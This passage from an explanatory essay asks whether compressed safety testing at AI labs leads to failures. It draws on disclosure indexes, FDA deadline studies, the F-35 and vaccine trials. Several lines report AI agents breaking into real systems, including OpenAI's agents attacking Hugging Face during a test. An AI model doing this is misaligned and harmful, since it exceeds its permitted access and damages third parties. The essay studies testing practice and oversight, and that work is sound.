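The sources in the Axios article were both inside and outside the companies, and the article gives no breakdown by team. The article is good evidence of a serious debate at both labs, but it can't show whether most employees, or most testers, share the doubts.

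Accounts from staff who resign or speak to journalists may overstate or understate the pressure. People who are content have little reason to call a journalist, and someone who resigns in protest may have stronger views than those who stay. But some worried employees keep quiet. Everyone who spoke to Kahn and colleagues asked for anonymity because they feared breaking confidentiality clauses. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI staff signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from such agreements so that they could warn the public.

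OpenAI welcomed debate and set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that readers would interpret the whistleblowers' letter based on what they already thought of the AI safety movement. A hotline may help an individual tester, but outsiders learn little from it unless the company publishes how many people use it and what happens to their reports.

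An anonymous survey of testers and product engineers would be better evidence of how common the pressure is, especially if an outside body ran it and published the response rate for each team. The questions could cover how many hours people worked before the last launch, whether they finished their planned tests, and whether they kept a concern to themselves. Turnover figures would also be useful if they covered both safety staff and the rest of the company over the same months, and included people who moved to other jobs within the company.

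## What studies can show about time pressure and safety

Even a good survey of staff would measure only how common time pressure is. To find out whether the pressure makes models less safe, researchers would have to compare hurried releases with unhurried ones and count what went wrong afterwards. They would also have to separate the effect of running reviews alongside development from the effect of shortening the time for reviews.

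### What a study would need

To tell whether a lab compressed its testing, researchers would need to know how many hours of testing it planned for each release and how many it carried out. They would also need to know how many of the completed hours testers spent on checkpoints and how many on the release candidate, to measure how much testing overlapped with development.

Researchers should define a failure before they see the results. A count of all complaints would mostly reflect how many people used the model. A more useful definition might be a serious fault found within 90 days of launch that one of the planned tests should have caught. The people who decide which faults qualify shouldn't know the schedule, because anyone who knows that testers had only three days will be tempted to blame every fault on the lack of time. The count also has to include harm before launch. A study of public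 releases alone would miss the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test.

Serious failures are rare, so a study of them would need many releases. Suppose that 5 percent of fully tested models fail seriously, against 15 percent of models whose tests the lab shortened. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 140 releases of each kind, or 280 in total. Three labs that each released a model every two months would take more than 15 years to produce that many. Researchers could instead count lesser faults, which are more common. If the rates were 30 and 60 percent, they would need only about 84 releases in total, which the same labs would produce in less than five years. However, the findings may not hold for catastrophes.

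The releases must also be comparable. This is hard to arrange, because models have become more capable over the same years in which some testers say their time has shrunk. The invented figures below describe 60 releases:

| Models | Failures after long tests | Failures after short tests |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| More capable | 4 of 10 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
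| All | 6 of 30 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |

Short tests look worse in the bottom row only because the more capable models, which fail more often, received most of them. Among models of similar capability, test length made no difference. If a lab instead gives extra time to the models it worries about most, long tests will appear to cause failures.

A lab could avoid much of this by using each release as its own comparison. After a shortened review, a second team could carry on with the full set of tests and record any serious faults the first team missed, so the lab wouldn't have to wait for a customer to be harmed. The lab could also plant known faults in copies of a model and randomly give testers either five or 20 days to find them. Both experiments would measure how many more faults testers find with the extra time, though neither would show whether managers act on the findings.

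### Failures make news and quiet launches don't

Journalists and investigators usually reconstruct a schedule only after something has gone wrong or someone has complained. Suppose they find that eight of ten failed launches had shortened tests. If labs shorten tests for eight in ten of all launches, the failed ones were no more rushed than the rest. Outsiders don't know how often labs shorten tests overall, so they can't make this comparison.

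Companies also disclose less than they used to about what happens after launch. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score developers on how much they publish about their main models. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Developers became less open about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of released models. A study of failures after launch would depend on information about use and effects.

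Part of the drop may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added new questions about data and monitoring, and it scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The score measures disclosure rather than safety. IBM received 95 points and xAI 14, so an outsider can learn much more about IBM's models than about xAI's, but the scores don't show whether IBM tests its models for longer.

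### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) deals more directly with testing. Its July edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, such as whether a company runs uplift trials, lets outsiders test its models before release and protects whistleblowers. Seven experts read the evidence and graded the companies on a scale from A+ to F, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C.

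The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. One question was about the longest continuous period that any outside tester had with the model before release. OpenAI, answering for GPT-5.5, and Google DeepMind, answering for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both chose the option for more than two weeks and up to three. The published answers give no period for Anthropic or Meta. Two identical answers can't show whether longer tests are associated with fewer failures. They also cover only the longest period, so other testers may have had only a few days.

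Another question was whether outside testers had finished before most of the company's teams could use the model. Meta said they had, while OpenAI said they finished afterwards. These answers are useful evidence of whether safety review overlapped with internal use, but again only one company gave each answer.

The companies also said whether they had released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they had. Google DeepMind said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests, and that the model card's summary hadn't mentioned them. OpenAI's column contains the same answer word for word, including the reference to Google's model. This looks like a copying error, so OpenAI's real answer is unclear.

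Some evidence suggests that the slowest tests are becoming less common. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had reported an uplift trial for its current flagship model. Anthropic had run such trials on Claude Opus 4.6, but for Opus 4.7, released ten weeks later, it relied on red teaming, long tasks for AI agents, and tests of knowledge and skill. OpenAI hadn't mentioned a randomised uplift trial since GPT-5's system card. It also told the institute that it had not fine-tuned GPT-5.5 on dangerous tasks to see how harmful it could become, a test its critics had asked about in 2025. OpenAI considers its tests of helpful-only versions sufficient for studying misuse.

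Faster releases may have left too little time for these tests. Anthropic may also have learned enough from Opus 4.6 to judge a slightly stronger successor without repeating months of work. Researchers would need to know whether Anthropic had planned a trial for Opus 4.7 and then dropped it to tell these explanations apart.

This edition added an indicator for major safety incidents and how companies responded to them. The index records some testing practices and failures, but it doesn't estimate how one affects the other. The institute acknowledges it can't independently verify the companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

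An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it would be to predict failures from the grades. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The same edition had also advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad access rather than after. Readers could have found reason for confidence in the ranking and for concern in the advice, and one incident can't establish which predicts trouble better.

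### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Medicine has better records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve each new drug, and the public can look up when it approved a drug and what warnings it added later. The FDA promises to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or within six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

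In a March 2008 paper in the New England Journal of Medicine, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied time pressure by comparing drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before these deadlines with drugs it had approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a drug's label. Fourteen percent of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3 percent of the others.

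The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, objected that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 88 of 314 drugs, or 28 percent, were in the deadline group. The two sides probably classified the drugs differently.

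Carpenter then published corrections. He admitted that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings", but said the FDA's own records had missed many more, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo so that others could check the work. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* added the results he obtained after extending the data through 2007:

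| Version of the analysis | Deadline drugs with a serious problem | Other drugs with a serious problem | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected, approvals from 1993 to 2005 | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

The gap stayed at about ten percentage points, but the ratio fell by more than half. The corrected percentages also represent few drugs, about 13 in the deadline group and 11 in the other, so four or five overlooked warnings can change the result considerably.

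In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again linked drug approvals made just before deadlines to later safety problems. They found that decisions piled up before deadlines, and suggested that the rush might harm the final discussions. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis omitted other obvious explanations. After accounting for both, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the critics had a stake in the result, but their objections still have to be answered from the data.

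One possible explanation is that difficult decisions take longer. Reviewers may approve an obviously safe drug early and argue about a doubtful one until the last week. The doubtful drug would then be more likely to have safety problems even if the reviewers had taken another month. Researchers can test this by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved soon after it, which were also difficult cases but got more review time. If the later drugs turned out just as badly, the deadline probably didn't cause the problems.

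This research is about compressed reviews. Drug companies have normally finished their main trials before they apply, so the deadline limits the time regulators have to read and debate the evidence rather than the time to produce it. The closest match at an AI lab is therefore the Safety Advisory Group's limited time to analyse the GPT-4o results, rather than the single week testers had.

The research gives some reason to worry about decisions made against a deadline, but its numbers don't apply to AI. A drug's formula stays the same while the FDA reviews it, whereas an AI model may change during its review. An AI lab's reviewers also work for the company that wants to sell the product, unlike the FDA's, and this could make a deadline more harmful. Carpenter cautioned that nobody could blame a deadline for any single drug's problems, and the same caution applies to a single AI release.

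### When better detection looks like worse safety

A count of later failures depends on how well people look for them. The Canadian study *How safe are new drugs?* examined drugs approved between 1990 and 2009 and found that 4.2 percent eventually left the market for safety reasons. The share didn't differ between the four five-year periods, which at first sight suggests that Canada's drug reviews remained equally strict.

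Over roughly the same years, however, reports of harmful reactions grew much faster than the use of medicines. Canada recorded 4,663 reports in 1998 and 41,923 in 2011, while retail prescriptions only about doubled, so the rate rose from about 18 to 80 reports per million prescriptions. If regulators had become better at noticing dangerous drugs, they should have withdrawn a larger share of them, unless something else had also changed. Reviews before approval may have become less strict, which the withdrawal figures alone couldn't show. The study concluded that researchers would need the regulator's internal documents to decide between these explanations.

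AI incident counts are similarly hard to interpret. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into real systems in 2026. The models may have become more dangerous, testing may have become more careless, or the companies may have started looking harder after the first disclosures. OpenAI extended its monitoring that summer, and a company that monitors more of its tests will find more incidents even if its models behave no worse. A researcher comparing incidents before and after that change would have to account for the extra monitoring.

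### Building the F-35 while testing it

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported for years on the overlap between development and production of the F-35 fighter. The Defense Department began buying production aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely started. The main programme of development flights ended in 2018, and the department approved full-rate production only in March 2024. By then, Lockheed Martin had built about 1,000 F-35s.

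When tests exposed a fault, engineers had to correct the design and refit aircraft that had already left the factory. In 2013, GAO reported an estimate of about $1.7 billion for this rework. Product engineers at an AI lab face the same kind of rework when they have to rebuild after a late finding, but it usually costs much less for software because a lab can replace a model on its own servers without recalling anything.

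The F-35 is a single programme with no comparison case. Auditors can add up the rework, but they can't observe how long the aircraft would have taken or what it would have cost if the department had finished testing first. GAO's figures also measure money and delay rather than accidents, so they are good evidence that overlap can be expensive but little evidence about whether it made the aircraft less safe to fly.

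The history of the production decision may be more useful to AI labs. The department formally kept the F-35 in "low-rate" production until the final tests were over, yet in some of those years Lockheed Martin delivered more than 130 aircraft. Most of what the production decision was meant to control went ahead before the decision was made. A lab could do the same by calling a model "experimental" or a "preview" while releasing it to millions of people.

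### Vaccine trials with overlapping phases

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of successfully overlapping development and safety testing. A vaccine normally goes through small trials for safety and dosage, larger ones for the immune response, and then a trial with thousands of people to test whether it prevents disease. Developers usually analyse the results of each phase before they pay for the next. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech combined phases in one continuous trial and prepared to manufacture the vaccine before they knew whether it worked.

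Pfizer and BioNTech still ran a large trial of their COVID-19 vaccine. They first tested several candidates on small groups and chose one partly because it had milder side effects. They then gave either that candidate or a placebo to more than 43,000 volunteers. According to the results in the New England Journal of Medicine, eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19, which corresponds to 95 percent protection. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December 2020, less than eight months after the first volunteers received an injection.

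This resembles a lab that uses early checkpoints to choose a design and then runs its full tests on the release candidate. The comparison fails if the lab keeps training the model during those tests, because Pfizer's large trial used the same formula that the public later got. Besides the overlap, the work also went quickly because governments paid in advance and the disease was spreading so fast that enough volunteers caught it within months.

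Overlap put the companies' money at risk rather than the public's safety, as long as regulators were willing to reject a vaccine that failed. CureVac, a German company, was preparing for large-scale production when its first vaccine proved only 48 percent effective. It withdrew its application in October 2021. An AI lab, unlike a vaccine company, decides for itself whether to release its product, and it would lose the money if it didn't.

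The vaccine schedule did leave some work until later. The FDA asked for about two months of safety data on at least half the volunteers before emergency use, and it granted full approval in August 2021 after a longer follow-up. Doctors also discovered rare side effects, such as inflammation of the heart in some young men, only after millions of people had been vaccinated. Running the same trial for longer wouldn't necessarily have revealed them, because extra time helps only with effects that take time to appear. If a side effect affects one vaccinated person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates about 21,700 people has roughly a 20 percent chance of including even one case, and a larger trial would improve those odds.

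### Speed and stability in software

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about the speed and stability of their releases. Its measures of speed include how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to reach users, and its measures of stability include the share of releases that need an urgent repair. For years, DORA has found that teams that do well on speed also tend to do well on stability.

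This contradicts the idea that fast releases must be careless, but it doesn't show that going faster makes software more reliable. Skilled teams with good automated tests may be better at both speed and reliability. A weaker team that copied their release schedule without their tests could have more failures. DORA also relies mainly on what people report about their own teams, so a team that fails to notice its faults will look stable.

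DORA's findings on AI tools show that delivery can be faster without being more stable. In 2024, DORA associated greater use of AI with slightly slower delivery and lower stability. Its 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 responses, associated AI use with faster delivery but still with lower stability. One plausible reason is that AI helps programmers write so much code that their colleagues and tests can't check it all. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026, when it produced training environments faster than its reviewers could vet them.

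The surveys don't distinguish between overlapping testing with development and compressing it. A team may release quickly because its tests run automatically during development, because it makes small changes that need little testing, or because it skips tests. The first two are often good practice, and an AI lab could reasonably follow them for a change it can reverse in minutes, such as a new filter or revised instructions.

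The findings are much weaker evidence about the release of a more capable model. Software teams usually learn of a failure quickly because something stops working, and they can restore the previous version. If a model gives someone instructions for building a weapon, the lab may not notice, and restoring the previous version would not take the instructions back.
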